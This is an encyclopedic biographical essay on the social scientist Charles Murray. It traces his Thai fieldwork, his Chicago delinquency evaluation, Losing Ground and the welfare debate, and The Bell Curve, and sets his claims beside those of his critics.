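# Charles Murray: his career from Losing Ground to the American Enterprise Institute

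## Education, Thailand and the evaluation of social programmes, 1961–1981

Charles Murray (born 1943) is an American political scientist and libertarian who has spent his working life in research firms and think tanks rather than universities. He became famous in 1984 with *Losing Ground*, which argued for abolishing most federal welfare. *The Bell Curve* (1994, with the psychologist Richard Herrnstein) and *Coming Apart* (2012) made him one of the most disputed social scientists in the United States. In 2006 he proposed replacing the whole welfare state with a yearly cash grant to every adult citizen.

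He entered Harvard in 1961 from Newton, a small town in Iowa. His degrees and posts since then are:

- 1965: BA in history, Harvard University
- 1965–67: Peace Corps volunteer in Thailand, followed by contract research there
- 1969–70 and 1974–81: research scientist, American Institutes for Research (AIR)
- 1974: PhD in political science, Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT)
- 1982–90: senior fellow, Manhattan Institute, a think tank in New York
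- 1990 onwards: American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank in Washington, where he now holds the F. A. Hayek Chair Emeritus in Cultural Studies

Biographies differ on two of these entries. Some date his move to the Manhattan Institute to 1981, the year he left AIR, but a list of his posts from the Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' association, gives 1982. The same list describes him as AEI's W. H. Brady Scholar, an older title, while the 2025 programme of the FreeCon conference lists him as holding the Hayek chair.

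Four terms recur throughout Murray's writing on welfare policy. A transfer is money, goods or services that government gives to some people or groups out of taxes that others pay. A means-tested benefit goes only to people whose income or wealth is below a set limit, so a recipient who starts to earn more may lose some or all of it. Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), the main American cash welfare programme until 1996, was means-tested and went mostly to single mothers. A negative income tax is a payment from the tax authority to people with low incomes that shrinks as their earnings rise. Suppose the government pays $6,000 to someone with no earnings and reduces the payment by 50 cents for each dollar earned. Someone who earns $4,000 then receives $4,000 and has $8,000 in total, and the payment reaches zero at earnings of $12,000. How fast the payment shrinks matters because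 the reduction works like a tax on taking a job.

### Thai villages

Murray arrived in Thailand with the Peace Corps in September 1965. The Communist Party of Thailand had begun an armed rebellion in the Northeast, the country's poorest and most isolated region. In *The Domino that Didn't Fall* (Atlantic Monthly, 1984), Murray described a response, mostly paid for by the United States, that included ranger units, psychological-operations teams, and many social and economic programmes to keep the villagers loyal. He considered himself part of that effort. After 1967 he studied the effects of rural development for two private American research groups, one under contract to the US Agency for International Development and the other to the Department of Defense. During this period he also worked for the American Institutes for Research (AIR), which did counter-insurgency research in Thailand for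 the US military.

Murray described the work more fully in *Charles Murray* (2014), an interview for Conversations with Bill Kristol. His task was to find out whether government assistance had improved life in the northeastern villages and whether the villagers liked it. Often they could not remember that a project had existed. When reminded of a scheme to grow a second crop each year, they said the crops had failed and they had given it up. They had also warned officials that a well in a certain spot would give bad water, but the officials had dug it there anyway. Around the fire at night, he learned that they wanted two things from the government in Bangkok: to catch water-buffalo thieves and to let villagers distil liquor for their own use.

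Murray's second lesson was about self-government. He recalled that villages without a government "change agent" had developed sophisticated ways of running their own affairs, and that these arrangements fell apart where an agent arrived.

Writing up the village study also introduced him to regression analysis, a statistical method that estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding others fixed. He went to MIT to learn as many statistical methods as he could. His thesis, *Investment and Tithing in Thai Villages* (1974), became a book in 1977 as *A Behavioral Study of Rural Modernization*. As the titles suggest, he studied modernization through two behaviours, investment and tithing. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *Biography*, a sympathetic account, he learned in the villages that aid was not necessarily a benefit, that fast change unsettled village life and pushed out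 customs that had grown up over generations, and that governments often misjudged what their citizens cared about.

"Most of what you read in my books I learned in Thai villages," Murray told Kristol. Although he went to MIT for the statistics, he said in the same interview that numbers are mainly good for checking an insight one already has, and that a researcher should not look for insights among significant coefficients.

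The two Thai lessons are not equally well supported, though. A patient interviewer could establish, by asking the villagers, that officials in Bangkok had misread them. The claim that change agents wrecked village government is causal, and it rests on comparing villages that had agents with villages that did not. Officials who were fighting an insurgency probably did not assign agents at random. If they sent them first to villages already in trouble, those villages would have looked worse whatever the agents did. Murray met the same problem again in Chicago, where it put his own figures in question.

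### Evaluation at AIR

From 1974 Murray worked for AIR in the United States, where he became its chief political scientist. Government agencies hired the firm to evaluate whether their programmes had the effect their sponsors wanted. An evaluator has to compare what happened to the participants with what would have happened to them without the programme, which nobody can observe. The best substitute is an experiment in which chance decides who enters the programme. Where that is impossible, evaluators often compare the same people before and after the programme, and then have to rule out other reasons why they might have changed.

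Murray supervised evaluations in urban education, welfare services, day care, teenage pregnancy, services for the elderly and criminal justice. The one that drew attention concerned young offenders.

In April 1976 AIR began to evaluate Unified Delinquency Intervention Services (UDIS), an Illinois programme for boys in and around Chicago whom a judge would otherwise have sent to a state reform school. UDIS used milder alternatives, from tutoring and counselling at home to group homes, wilderness courses and residential centres. Neither UDIS nor the reform schools did well on the usual measure, rearrest, as police arrested almost 70 per cent of each group again within a year of release. Murray's team then compared the number of arrests before and after, and found very large drops in both groups.

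The first report, in 1978, reached the national newspapers and drew heavy criticism. A federal grant paid for a second study with a larger sample and a longer follow-up. Charles Murray and Louis Cox described this study for the Justice Department in *Juvenile Corrections and the Chronic Delinquent* (1979) and published the research as a book, *Beyond Probation*, the same year.

Their main sample was 317 Chicago boys who entered the reform schools between October 1974 and July 1976. The typical boy was first arrested soon after he turned twelve and had been arrested 13.6 times before a court sent him to reform school. Together the boys had 718 charges for burglary, 183 for armed robbery and 14 for homicide. On average, they entered just before turning sixteen and stayed 10.8 months.

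In the year before they went in, the boys averaged 6.3 arrests each. After release they averaged 2.9 arrests over 16.8 months on the street, or about 2.1 a year, a fall of 67 per cent. Murray and Cox called this the "suppression effect". The standard measure would have hidden it by counting as failures the 82 per cent of boys who were arrested again within a year. Their defence of counting arrests instead is a good one. The boys went back to the same streets, where the police knew them, and a drop from six arrests a year to two still benefits the neighbours.

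### Would the arrests have fallen anyway?

In *A Reanalysis of UDIS*, McCleary, Gordon and colleagues (1978) bought the data tape of the first study and concluded that it contained no evidence of a suppression effect. Their central objection was regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high measurement to be followed by a more ordinary one. They explained it with dice. If someone rolls many pairs, keeps only those that total more than seven, says a magic phrase over them and rolls them again, most will show a lower total, though the phrase has no effect. A pair that showed eleven has a 92 per cent chance of coming up lower the second time.

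Arrests can behave in the same way. If a boy is arrested at random, at a steady average of once every three months, some half-years will bring no arrests and a few will bring four. A judge who sends him away at the fourth arrest in six months is acting at a peak, and there is an 86 per cent chance that an ordinary half-year afterwards will bring fewer than four. McCleary and colleagues simulated 1,000 such careers on a computer. The judges in the simulation looked back over two to twenty months of a boy's record, and the sentence had no effect on his later behaviour. The combined arrest rate still rose before the sentence and dropped sharply after it, much as in the real data.

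They also objected that the first study had lost track of 103 boys, over a fifth of the sample, whom they took to be the most active offenders. They added that boys commit fewer offences as they grow up, so some of the drop would come from the boys getting older in custody.

Murray and Cox had good answers to both objections. In the new study 49 boys were still locked up when observation ended. Arrests fell by 67.4 per cent among boys who entered early, of whom only 8 per cent were still inside, and by 66.9 per cent among those who entered late, of whom 25 per cent were still inside, so the missing boys can hardly have mattered much. As for age, released boys had far fewer arrests than boys of the same age who had not yet gone in. The critics themselves estimated that arrests fell by 55 per cent for a boy released at fifteen and 69 per cent for one released at nineteen, so most of the drop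 remained even at the youngest ages.

Regression to the mean is a harder objection to dismiss. Murray and Cox replied that the boys' arrests had climbed steadily over several years, with no sudden burst before the sentence. They also found it implausible that a judge would weigh two months of one boy's record and two years of another's when nothing in the records explained the difference. Arrests still fell by 47 per cent when they excluded the last six months before the sentence, and by 39 per cent when they excluded the whole last year.

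That deals with a short burst of arrests, but not fully with selection over a long record. All 317 boys were in the sample because their arrests had piled up until a court acted, and Murray and Cox accepted that there was no control group of boys with equally bad records who had stayed free. Earlier research could not settle the question. Murray and Cox cited as confirmation two experiments by the sociologist LaMar Empey, in Utah and California, where arrests among institutionalized boys had fallen by 61 to 73 per cent. McCleary and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same two studies. They argued that if very different programmes all produce the same large drop, the drop probably comes from the way of measuring.

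### What the milder placements add

Murray and Cox's comparison of the reform schools with the various parts of UDIS gives a better clue. The figures below count arrests per boy per year. They use a cruder calculation that overstates the later arrests of boys who soon returned to custody, so the reform schools show a fall of 55 per cent here instead of 67.

| First placement | Boys | Arrests before | Arrests after | Fall |
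| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Services at home | 157 | 5.73 | 3.52 | 39% |
| Group home | 40 | 5.50 | 2.79 | 49% |
| Wilderness course | 14 | 7.57 | 3.68 | 51% |
| Out-of-town residential camp | 45 | 7.07 | 3.12 | 56% |
| Intensive residential care | 11 | 7.73 | 1.61 | 79% |
| State reform school | 317 | 6.28 | 2.82 | 55% |

The boys who stayed at home are the closest the study has to a comparison group. They too were selected when their arrests were at a peak, and they too grew older, so their arrests should also have fallen. They fell by 2.2 a year, while the reform-school boys' arrests fell by 3.5. This suggests that custody accounts for about 1.25 fewer arrests per boy per year, a gap too large to be explained by chance, and that much of the reported drop has other causes. The estimate is rough because the boys at home were receiving services and judges did not assign boys at random.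 But probation officers told the researchers that the harder cases tended to go to reform school, which would make the gap too small. The 79 per cent figure for intensive care is less reliable. It rests on eleven boys whose arrests had jumped from under three to nearly eight in the year before placement, and regression to the mean would be expected after such a rise.

Murray and Cox also had supporting evidence from a random sample of 1,482 boys born in 1960 with at least one juvenile arrest in Chicago. They compared arrests at the same ages before and after probation, and found no fall. If picking boys at a bad moment were enough to produce a large drop by this method, arrests should have dropped after probation too. McDowall, McCleary and colleagues (1981), in *Regression Artifacts in Correctional Program Evaluations*, restated the critics' case that choosing the worst offenders makes any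 treatment look better than it is. An experiment with an untreated group could have settled the matter, but few judges would have released a boy with thirteen arrests to take part in one.

In the most contested evaluation of Murray's years at AIR, he and Cox concluded that a government intervention worked. They also warned against "lock 'em up" remedies and noted that some of the gentler residential programmes did at least as well as the reform schools. Murray's doubts were fed by the long period before reform school, when the courts did very little. In the sample of boys born in 1960, 71 per cent of repeat arrests involved a boy who had not yet received an official sanction. On Conversations with Bill Kristol, Murray described a boy of sixteen or seventeen who was indignant at being locked up, because the police had picked him up for worse things before and nothing had followed. "Why did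 they send me here now?" the boy asked. Murray thought it a fair question, and said he kept finding programmes in which it made sense, from the recipient's position, to do things that would ruin him later.

That is the start of an argument about incentives, but neither the Thai nor the Chicago research measured whether AFDC or any other transfer led people to work less or to have children outside marriage. If anything, a reform school that lowers arrests is evidence that the state can change behaviour for the better. When Murray left AIR in 1981, he suspected, with good reason, that officials misjudge the people they set out to help. He developed his theory of welfare later, at the Manhattan Institute, where he wrote *Losing Ground*.

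## Losing Ground, 1984: the case for abolishing welfare and the dispute over its evidence

In the autumn of 1982 Joan Kennedy Taylor, director of publications at the Manhattan Institute, telephoned Murray unexpectedly. She had read one of his articles in *The Public Interest*, a policy quarterly, and asked if he would expand it into a book. The institute was short of money, but its president, William Hammett, found $33,000 for an advance on royalties, as Murray recalled in *In Our Hands* (2006). About $25,000 of the institute's money for the book came from the John M. Olin Foundation, a backer of conservative causes. The editors of *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, later acknowledged that the institute had enabled Murray to spend a year on the book and had then worked hard to promote it.

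In *Losing Ground: American Social Policy, 1950–1980*, published in the autumn of 1984, Murray concluded that President Lyndon Johnson's War on Poverty of the mid-1960s and the programmes that followed it had hurt the poor. A review called *Murray's Modest Proposal* compared the book's rapid spread through Washington with that of Michael Harrington's *The Other America*, which had helped to inspire the War on Poverty.

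### Harold and Phyllis

Murray asked why many measures of poor people's lives stopped improving or got worse after 1965, even though government was spending far more on the poor. The official poverty rate fell from 30 per cent in 1950 to 13 per cent by the end of the 1960s, but it was still 13 per cent in 1980, according to figures the sociologist Christopher Jencks gave in The New York Review of Books (1985). Murray put more weight on "latent" poverty, the share of people who would be poor without any transfers, which rose from 18 per cent in 1968 to 22 per cent in 1980. Black teenagers were dropping out of the labour force, and their unemployment rate was rising relative to that of white teenagers. Crime rose, and so did the share of births outside marriage, with an especially sharp turn among black Americans in the mid-1960s.

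Murray did not think the economy, population change or racism could explain this. He thought the poor had responded sensibly, as they always had, to rules that everyone else had changed. "We tried to provide more for the poor and produced more poor instead," he wrote.

To show how, he invented a young couple in Pennsylvania, Harold and Phyllis. They are unmarried and have little education, and Phyllis is pregnant. Jencks restated their choices in 1984 dollars. In 1960 Phyllis can get about $70 a week from AFDC if she stays single. She cannot add wages to it, and the welfare office will cut her off if it finds a man living with her. If she marries Harold and he takes a minimum-wage job, they will have $124 a week, so they marry.

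By 1970 the Supreme Court has struck down the "man in the house" rule, and AFDC, food stamps and Medicaid (public health cover for the poor) are together worth roughly as much as a minimum-wage job. Murray argued that as long as Harold and Phyllis stay unmarried, his wages do not reduce her benefits, and they can live on both. The couple are no lazier than they were in the 1960 version, but marriage and steady work have become less advantageous in the short run, even though they would still benefit the couple later.

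### Three laws and a proposal

Murray argued in *Losing Ground* (1984) that better-designed programmes could not avoid this, and he offered three "laws" that he thought applied to every social programme in a free society.

According to the law of imperfect selection, any written rule about who qualifies for a transfer will exclude some people who need it more than others who get it. Earlier generations accepted this because they thought undeserved help did harm. Once people stop believing that, the decent response to every hard case is to widen eligibility, so programmes keep growing.

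Murray's law of unintended rewards holds that any transfer makes it more worthwhile to be in the condition that prompted it. He granted that nobody becomes a paraplegic to get free medical care. But a laid-off worker with unemployment insurance may turn down a job in another town that he would otherwise have taken. Murray was glad that the man could do so, but argued that the man's unemployment was no longer wholly involuntary.

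His best-known real example was the "thirty and a third" rule of 1967, which let mothers on AFDC keep the first $30 of their monthly earnings, and a third of the rest, without losing benefits. Jencks calculated that a mother of three in Oregon in 1970 who took home $250 a month from a laundry could collect another $78 by going on AFDC. Like a negative income tax, the rule gave mothers on welfare a reason to work but also encouraged working mothers to go on welfare.

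The law of net harm concerns behaviour that people are reluctant to change. The Marine Corps can teach good work habits to recruits who are no readier for a job than the hard-core unemployed, because it can punish them and they have agreed to accept it. Trainees would leave a job-training scheme that tried this, so it has to rely on rewards. Murray argued that rewards big enough to succeed would make long-term unemployment attractive to people who were not unemployed. In practice, he argued, programmes offered enough to draw people in but too little to change them. This is at least consistent with his findings on the Chicago reform schools, which did not need the boys' consent.

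The law of unintended rewards is close to a truism, but the law of net harm is a much bolder claim. It depends on how many people would choose years of unemployment to qualify for a training place, and Murray had no figure for that.

He then proposed, as a thought experiment, to scrap all federal welfare and income support for people of working age: AFDC, Medicaid, food stamps, unemployment insurance, workers' compensation, subsidized housing, disability insurance "and the rest". People would have to rely on jobs, relatives, friends and whatever help local government or charities funded. He expected young men to find that they could hold a low-paid job, and parents to try harder to keep a daughter from bringing home a baby they would have to support. He also expected families who had always worked to regain the respect of their neighbours, which he thought welfare had taken from them.

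Murray accepted that many people would be left without help. He restored unemployment insurance in his proposal almost at once, because he thought it did little harm and most people in trouble needed only temporary help. For the rest he relied on local help. He thought a mother who asked for day care so that she could work would find plenty of it. She might not find an indefinite cash grant, but that did not trouble him. He argued that a city's version of AFDC would do less damage than the federal one because neighbours and local officials know whom they are dealing with, places can learn from one another's experiments, and people who dislike a local system can move.

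Murray makes the book's moral case by asking parents which family they would choose for their child if the child were orphaned tomorrow: a very poor one that has always worked and will insist on school, or one that has never worked and has plenty of food and clothes provided by others. He thought the choice obvious, and asked how anyone could support a system based on the opposite choice for other people's children. Most parents would probably agree with him about the two families, but his argument works only if transfers turn the first kind of family into the second, which his critics denied.

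### The income experiments

The most rigorous evidence came from trials of a guaranteed income, a regular cash payment that keeps everyone's income from falling below a set minimum. The economist Milton Friedman had proposed a negative income tax in the early 1960s to replace all other transfers. The federal government later tested versions of it in New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Iowa and Indiana and, most ambitiously, in Seattle and Denver. Researchers randomly assigned some low-income families to a payment plan and left others under the existing system as a control group. The plans differed in the size of the minimum and in how fast the payment shrank as earnings rose. Murray's own study of delinquents had lacked a randomly assigned control group, so it was reasonable for him to rely on these trials.

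Families who received the payments worked less. According to the final report, published in 1983, husbands in Seattle and Denver worked about 9 per cent fewer hours and wives about 20 per cent fewer. Murray stressed that the effect was largest among the youngest recipients, who were just starting their working lives, and that at most of the sites more marriages broke up among participants than among controls.

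The finding on work has held up, and it contradicts the claim that transfers have no effect. But a husband who works 9 per cent less still has a job, and an effect of that size cannot explain the collapse in employment among young black men.

The finding on marriage is much shakier. Glen Cain, an economist at the University of Wisconsin, and Douglas Wissoker reanalysed the Seattle and Denver data in the *American Journal of Sociology* in 1990. They separated the effect of the cash from that of the job counselling and training that some families also received, and found no reliable effect of the payments on break-ups among couples with children. Michael Hannan and Nancy Tuma, who had reported the original result, defended it in the same journal. Both analyses have limited relevance to Phyllis, because the experiments mostly enrolled existing families and she was deciding whether to marry.

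### Did the poor lose ground?

Murray's critics were most convincing on the economy. He had argued that the 1970s were at least as prosperous as the 1950s, because gross national product grew by 3.2 per cent a year in the 1970s against 2.7 per cent between 1953 and 1959. In a 1985 letter to The Wilson Quarterly, which had printed an essay drawn from the book, Frank Levy of the University of Maryland pointed out that output grew in the 1970s because more people went out to work, not because each worker produced more. The baby-boom generation had grown up, women were taking jobs and couples were putting off children, so the working share of the population rose from 40 to 48 per cent. These changes did nothing for a poor single mother who already had children.

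Cain made the same point in *Losing Ground: A Critique* (1985), a collection by McLanahan, Cain and other poverty researchers at Wisconsin. The median income of white male workers, adjusted for inflation, rose by 2.4 per cent a year from 1948 to 1973, then fell by 2.4 per cent a year until 1982. Murray was wrong on this point, and the error matters because a stagnant economy is the obvious alternative explanation for why poverty stopped falling.

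Jencks also recalculated the poverty rate, using a better measure of inflation and counting food stamps, housing and medical benefits at what they saved the recipient. By his estimate, poverty fell from 29 per cent in 1950 to 18 per cent in 1965 and 10 per cent in 1980. Government spending on "social welfare" had grown enormously, but most of it went on programmes such as Social Security pensions and schools. Spending on cash, food and housing for the poor grew only from 1 to 2 per cent of GNP. In the same Wisconsin collection, Sheldon Danziger and Peter Gottschalk called social programmes a partial solution to poverty and not a cause of it.

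Murray replied that these were the wrong numbers. In *Losing Ground Two Years Later* (1986), he wrote that the national debate should use numbers that left out all welfare, in cash or in kind, because the War on Poverty had set out to make working-age people independent. He described its founders' promise fairly, but latent poverty is a poor measure of independence. As Jencks pointed out, one major reason latent poverty rose was that better pensions let old people stop working and live on their own. Murray did not object to that, and his proposal exempted the elderly.

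### Did welfare cause the change in families?

The harder dispute was over whether welfare had caused the rise in families headed by women. In 1980 dollars, AFDC for a family of four was worth $388 a month in 1965 and $435 in 1970. With food stamps added, benefits reached $577 in 1972, but inflation had reduced them to $495 by 1980. Using data from the Harvard economists David Ellwood and Lawrence Summers, Robert Greenstein argued in *The New Republic* that if generous benefits had been breaking up families, lower benefits should have slowed the process, but the number of families headed by women kept rising. Murray answered in a letter that *National Review* printed as *How to Lie with Statistics* (1986).

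The argument is good but not decisive, because even after the fall, the 1980 package was worth over a quarter more than AFDC alone in 1965. Someone who thinks welfare became enough for a single mother to live on in the late 1960s would not expect a 14 per cent cut to bring back the old habits.

Differences between states provide a harder test of Murray's theory. In 1984 AFDC paid a family of four $120 a month in Mississippi and $676 in New York. Food stamps narrowed the gap between states because they paid more where AFDC paid less, but it was still large. If Murray was right, states with higher benefits should have had more births outside marriage. Ellwood and Mary Jo Bane found that these states tended to have fewer, even after adjusting for race, income and education. They also found no consistent effect on such births when states raised their benefits.

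Sara McLanahan, a sociologist in the Wisconsin group, objected to Murray's use of the share of all births that were to unmarried women. That share can rise because married couples have fewer babies or because fewer people marry, even if single women behave as before. McLanahan looked instead at births per 1,000 unmarried women. Among black women, this rate rose sharply from 1945 to 1960, levelled off, and then declined after 1965, just as welfare was expanding. McLanahan's rate is the better measure for testing a theory about what a pregnant Phyllis decides. However, it also counts women who put off marriage, whether or not they might have had a child, and this lowers the rate.

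The story of Harold and Phyllis had gaps. Jencks noted that Phyllis would have had to lie to the welfare office, because the law still required her to report any money Harold gave her. Three-quarters of first-time unmarried mothers in 1975 spent the baby's first year in their parents' home, where the rules about boyfriends hardly mattered. Harold had also always been free to leave, so if he cared only about money, he would not have married Phyllis in 1960 either.

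Jencks and McLanahan both accepted that higher benefits made single mothers more likely to set up their own households and slower to remarry. They disagreed about divorce, although both relied on a study by Ellwood and Bane. Jencks took the study to mean that cutting a typical state's benefit by about half would reduce the number of divorced women by a tenth, while McLanahan called the effect weak or non-existent. Jencks did not regard such divorces as harmful, because a woman whose husband drinks and beats her is better off if she can afford to leave him. Murray had assumed, without showing it, that the long-run harm outweighed such gains.

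Murray had a better reply on class. Jencks had remarked that births outside marriage were also rising among film stars and college graduates, who did not need AFDC. Murray examined towns in Ohio and found that poverty and education explained 67 per cent of the variation in births outside marriage among whites and 79 per cent among blacks. In affluent Shaker Heights, fewer than 2 per cent of white births were outside marriage, compared with 25 per cent in depressed Portsmouth. Such births occurred mostly among the poor, though Murray admitted that his findings did not explain why.

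His more general defence, also from 1986, was that economists were measuring the wrong thing. By welfare dependency he meant a state of mind that grew out of welfare "or some constellation of effects facilitated by welfare", and he thought no variable in use came close to capturing it. He also cited "status rewards", the respect that neighbours give or withhold. A menial job is worth more than its wage to a man whose neighbours admire him for taking care of his own, and less if they call him a chump. Such attitudes could spread from one state to another and outlast a cut in benefits, so the evidence on AFDC payments need not refute this version of the theory. But this version is very hard to test. It also brings Murray closer to Jencks, who thought that changing attitudes to sex, law and privacy lay behind both the rise in single motherhood and the loosening of AFDC.

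Murray's confidence varied with the occasion. In the book he wrote that there was "no real question" that abolition would bring the results he promised. In April 1985, in *Are the Poor 'Losing Ground'?*, he said that the book made "too many speculative interpretations to lend itself to airtight proof". The later statement is more accurate. In a lecture quoted in Crisis Magazine's *Charles Murray & His Critics*, Daniel Patrick Moynihan, the senator who had warned about the black family in 1965, said that AFDC "probably leads to more single parent households somewhat" but that larger claims had no foundation. Later research is roughly consistent with this. In the economist Robert Moffitt's survey of the field, *The Effect of Welfare on Marriage and Fertility* (1998), a slight majority of studies found that benefits reduced marriage or raised births outside it, but the estimates varied widely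 with the method, and the effect could not explain the long rise in such births.

### The 1996 welfare law

In August 1996 President Bill Clinton signed a law that abolished AFDC. The Federalist Society notes that *Losing Ground* has been credited as the law's intellectual foundation, and the claim has some merit. Michael Barone reported in *The Battle Over 'Losing Ground'* (1985) that Murray readily admitted his plan was visionary and exceedingly unlikely to be adopted. But by November 1993 the columnist Charles Krauthammer was proposing to stop the payments outright and saying that he was merely echoing Murray. White House talking points of May 1994, excerpted by Contemporary Thinkers, quote Clinton as saying of Murray, "I think his analysis is essentially right," though Clinton was less sure about the prescription.

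The law fell far short of what Murray had proposed. It gave states fixed grants for cash assistance, required recipients to work, and set a five-year limit on federally funded cash payments, but it kept Medicaid and food stamps. Three years earlier, Congress had also increased aid to working poor parents by expanding the earned income tax credit, which tops up low wages.

Murray had even predicted that the law's central idea would fail. In 1986 "workfare", which makes recipients work for their benefits, was newly popular with both parties. He expected early success stories, then evaluations showing that little had changed, while recipients learned to exploit the rules. He was too pessimistic, because the number of families on cash welfare fell from about five million in 1994 to a little over two million in 2000, and the share of never-married mothers with jobs rose from under half in the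 early 1990s to about two-thirds. A booming economy and the bigger tax credit explain much of this change, as the economist Rebecca Blank concluded in *Evaluating Welfare Reform in the United States* (2002), but the new rules also mattered. This supports Murray's general view that poor people respond to incentives but counts against his belief that government could not use incentives to get them into work.

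Marriage did not change in the same way. Unmarried women had 32 per cent of American births in 1996, 33 per cent in 2000 and 41 per cent in 2009. Births to teenagers fell a great deal, but they had been falling since 1991. Murray could fairly say that nobody had tried his proposal, since a single mother could still get food stamps and Medicaid. But he had promised a drastic fall in births to single teenagers and a reversal of the trend in family breakdown. When more than half of the families on cash welfare left it, at least some of that reversal should have been visible.

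## At the American Enterprise Institute: The Bell Curve, 1994, and Coming Apart, 2012

By the time Congress abolished AFDC in 1996, Murray had spent six years at the American Enterprise Institute and published *The Bell Curve*, a far more divisive book than *Losing Ground*. The book began in 1986, when he was invited to comment at the American Psychological Association on two papers that used IQ to explain crime and unemployment. He said on *Conversations with Bill Kristol* that he had thought IQ tests were biased and measured little, until the papers' bibliographies led him to a rigorous literature that nobody was talking about. In 1989 he called Richard Herrnstein, a Harvard psychologist who had written on the inheritance of intelligence since the early 1970s, to make sure they weren't both working on the same book. Herrnstein suggested that they write it together, and Murray agreed that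 afternoon.

### The move to AEI

According to Rethinking Schools' *The Bell Curve*, a critical account, the Manhattan Institute suggested that Murray leave before his research for what became *The Bell Curve* caused the institute major embarrassment. Eric Alterman, another critic, writes in Media Matters' *You've got to be taught to hate and fear* that an attempt to place Murray at the more centrist Brookings Institution failed before AEI took him in. By November 1990 he was at AEI and working with Herrnstein, according to DeParle (1990), *Washington at Work; An Architect of the Reagan Vision Plunges Into Inquiry*, in the New York Times.

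His funding moved with him. The Bradley Foundation, a conservative grant-maker in Milwaukee, had supported him since 1986 with stipends that Inside Philanthropy's *The Forever Grant* puts at about $100,000 to $160,000 a year. Alterman counts more than $500,000 from Bradley during the four years of work on *The Bell Curve*. Murphy's *Racism Issue Dogs Bradley Foundation* (2016) gives about $700,000, at $100,000 a year. That rate implies seven years of writing, but the collaboration lasted from 1989 to June 1994, so Murphy's total probably includes earlier stipends. Neither critic shows that the foundation shaped the book's conclusions, but its money allowed Murray to continue a project that his employer had backed away from.

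AEI takes no official positions and relies largely on donations. Its scholars have no students to teach, but the institute expects them to write books and articles, brief officials and testify before Congress. This gave Murray time for long projects, though no academic referee had to approve a book before publication. His title sometimes carried a donor's name. The Independent called him AEI's "Bradley Fellow", and he became its W. H. Brady Scholar in 2003.

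AEI gave Murray its highest honour, the Irving Kristol Award, in March 2009. In his award lecture, *The Happiness of the People* (2009), he argued that European welfare states protect people from so much adversity that they take away the sources of deep satisfaction. He became a scholar emeritus around his seventy-fifth birthday in January 2018, according to Conversations with Bill Kristol's *Charles Murray III* (2018).

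### IQ against parents' status

Herrnstein died of cancer in September 1994, a week before the first bound copies arrived. In an interview for C-SPAN's *The Bell Curve* (1994), Murray said that *Losing Ground* had sold 30,000 copies in hardback and that he had doubted the publisher could sell a first printing of 50,000. By December, 300,000 copies of *The Bell Curve* were in print.

Herrnstein and Murray argued that intelligence had become the main factor sorting Americans into classes. They wrote that elite colleges now gathered the brightest young people from across the country, and that employers paid them more and more for their ability. Poverty, unemployment, crime and births outside marriage, they said, were more common among people of low intelligence. They claimed that a young person's IQ predicted these outcomes better than the parents' education, jobs and income did.

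Herrnstein and Murray took their data from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, in which the Labor Department has followed about 12,700 Americans aged 14 to 22 in 1979. Nearly all of them took the armed forces' entrance tests in 1980, and Herrnstein and Murray used the verbal and mathematical parts as a measure of IQ. For the main analyses they kept only non-Hispanic whites, so that race could not account for the results. The table gives some of the percentages before adjustment for family background.

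| IQ | Below 75 | 75–90 | 90–110 | 110–125 | Above 125 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Living in poverty | 30 | 16 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Men out of the labour force for over a month in the year | 22 | 19 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Men who had ever been in jail or prison | 7 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Mothers who had a baby outside marriage | 32 | 17 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

Herrnstein and Murray then used regression to separate the effect of IQ from that of parents' status, which they measured with an index. Someone with an average IQ whose parents were near the very bottom of the index had roughly a one in nine chance of being poor at about thirty. Someone whose parents had average status but whose IQ was equally low on its own scale had about a one in four chance. They also warned that IQ usually explained less than a tenth of the variation between people, so nobody could predict one person's life from a test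 score.

### What the critics found

The economists Arthur Goldberger and Charles Manski reviewed *The Bell Curve* in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 1995. They objected to the book's comparison of IQ with parents' status. Because the two have no common unit, Herrnstein and Murray compared the effect of a typical step up one scale with that of a typical step up the other. The size of a typical step on the status scale depends on what goes into the index, and a crude index will make family background look weak however much it matters. Goldberger and Manski added that even a fair comparison would be of little use to a government, which needs to know what a given programme costs and achieves. Goldberger had made a related point about heredity years earlier, when he argued that glasses correct poor eyesight even if it is largely genetic.

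Claude Fischer and five other Berkeley sociologists reanalyzed data from the same survey in *Inequality by Design* (1996). They corrected the index, which had given its components equal weight and filled gaps in the income data with averages. They added other features of a young person's surroundings, such as the number of siblings, the region and the school. With these included, social environment mattered more for poverty than the test score did. They also argued that the test largely measured what people had learned at school, since many who took it in 1980 had already finished high school and others had dropped out.

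The last objection is partly right. Christopher Winship and Sanders Korenman later estimated that a year of schooling raises the score by two to four points, so the test does not measure an ability fixed before school began. But bright children also stay at school longer, so attributing all of their later success to schooling understates what ability contributes.

Murray's best answer was to compare siblings. In his 1998 AEI monograph *Income Inequality and IQ*, he looked at siblings from the same survey who had grown up in the same home but had different scores. The sibling with the higher score tended to go further in school and earn more, and parental income or neighbourhood could not explain the difference. A review on Brown University's website called him "chastened perhaps, but unrepentant".

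Korenman and Winship had already compared siblings in *A Reanalysis of The Bell Curve* (1995). They found little sign that Herrnstein and Murray had overstated the effect of IQ on most adult outcomes, which supports Murray against critics who thought the scores merely reflected family background. But they also found that the book had badly understated the effect of family background, which was at least as important as IQ and possibly more so. The book's claim that IQ matters more than family therefore did not hold up. Sibling comparisons cannot restore that claim, because they remove the effect of the shared home and so cannot show how large it is.

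The claim of a historical trend held up less well. Robert Hauser and Min-Hsiung Huang examined the scores of about 12,500 adults who took a short vocabulary test between 1974 and 1994. They found no support for the claim that occupations had increasingly sorted people by ability.

### Race

Chapter 13 drew most of the attention. Herrnstein and Murray reported that black Americans scored about 15 IQ points lower than white Americans on average, with a large overlap between the groups. They argued that biased tests did not explain the gap, because the scores did not underpredict how black students and workers would perform, and that differences in parents' socioeconomic status explained only part of it. They thought the gap was narrowing. They granted that a trait can be highly heritable within each of two groups without genes causing the difference between them. But they thought it "highly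 likely" that both genes and environment contributed to the gap, and called themselves "resolutely agnostic" about the proportions.

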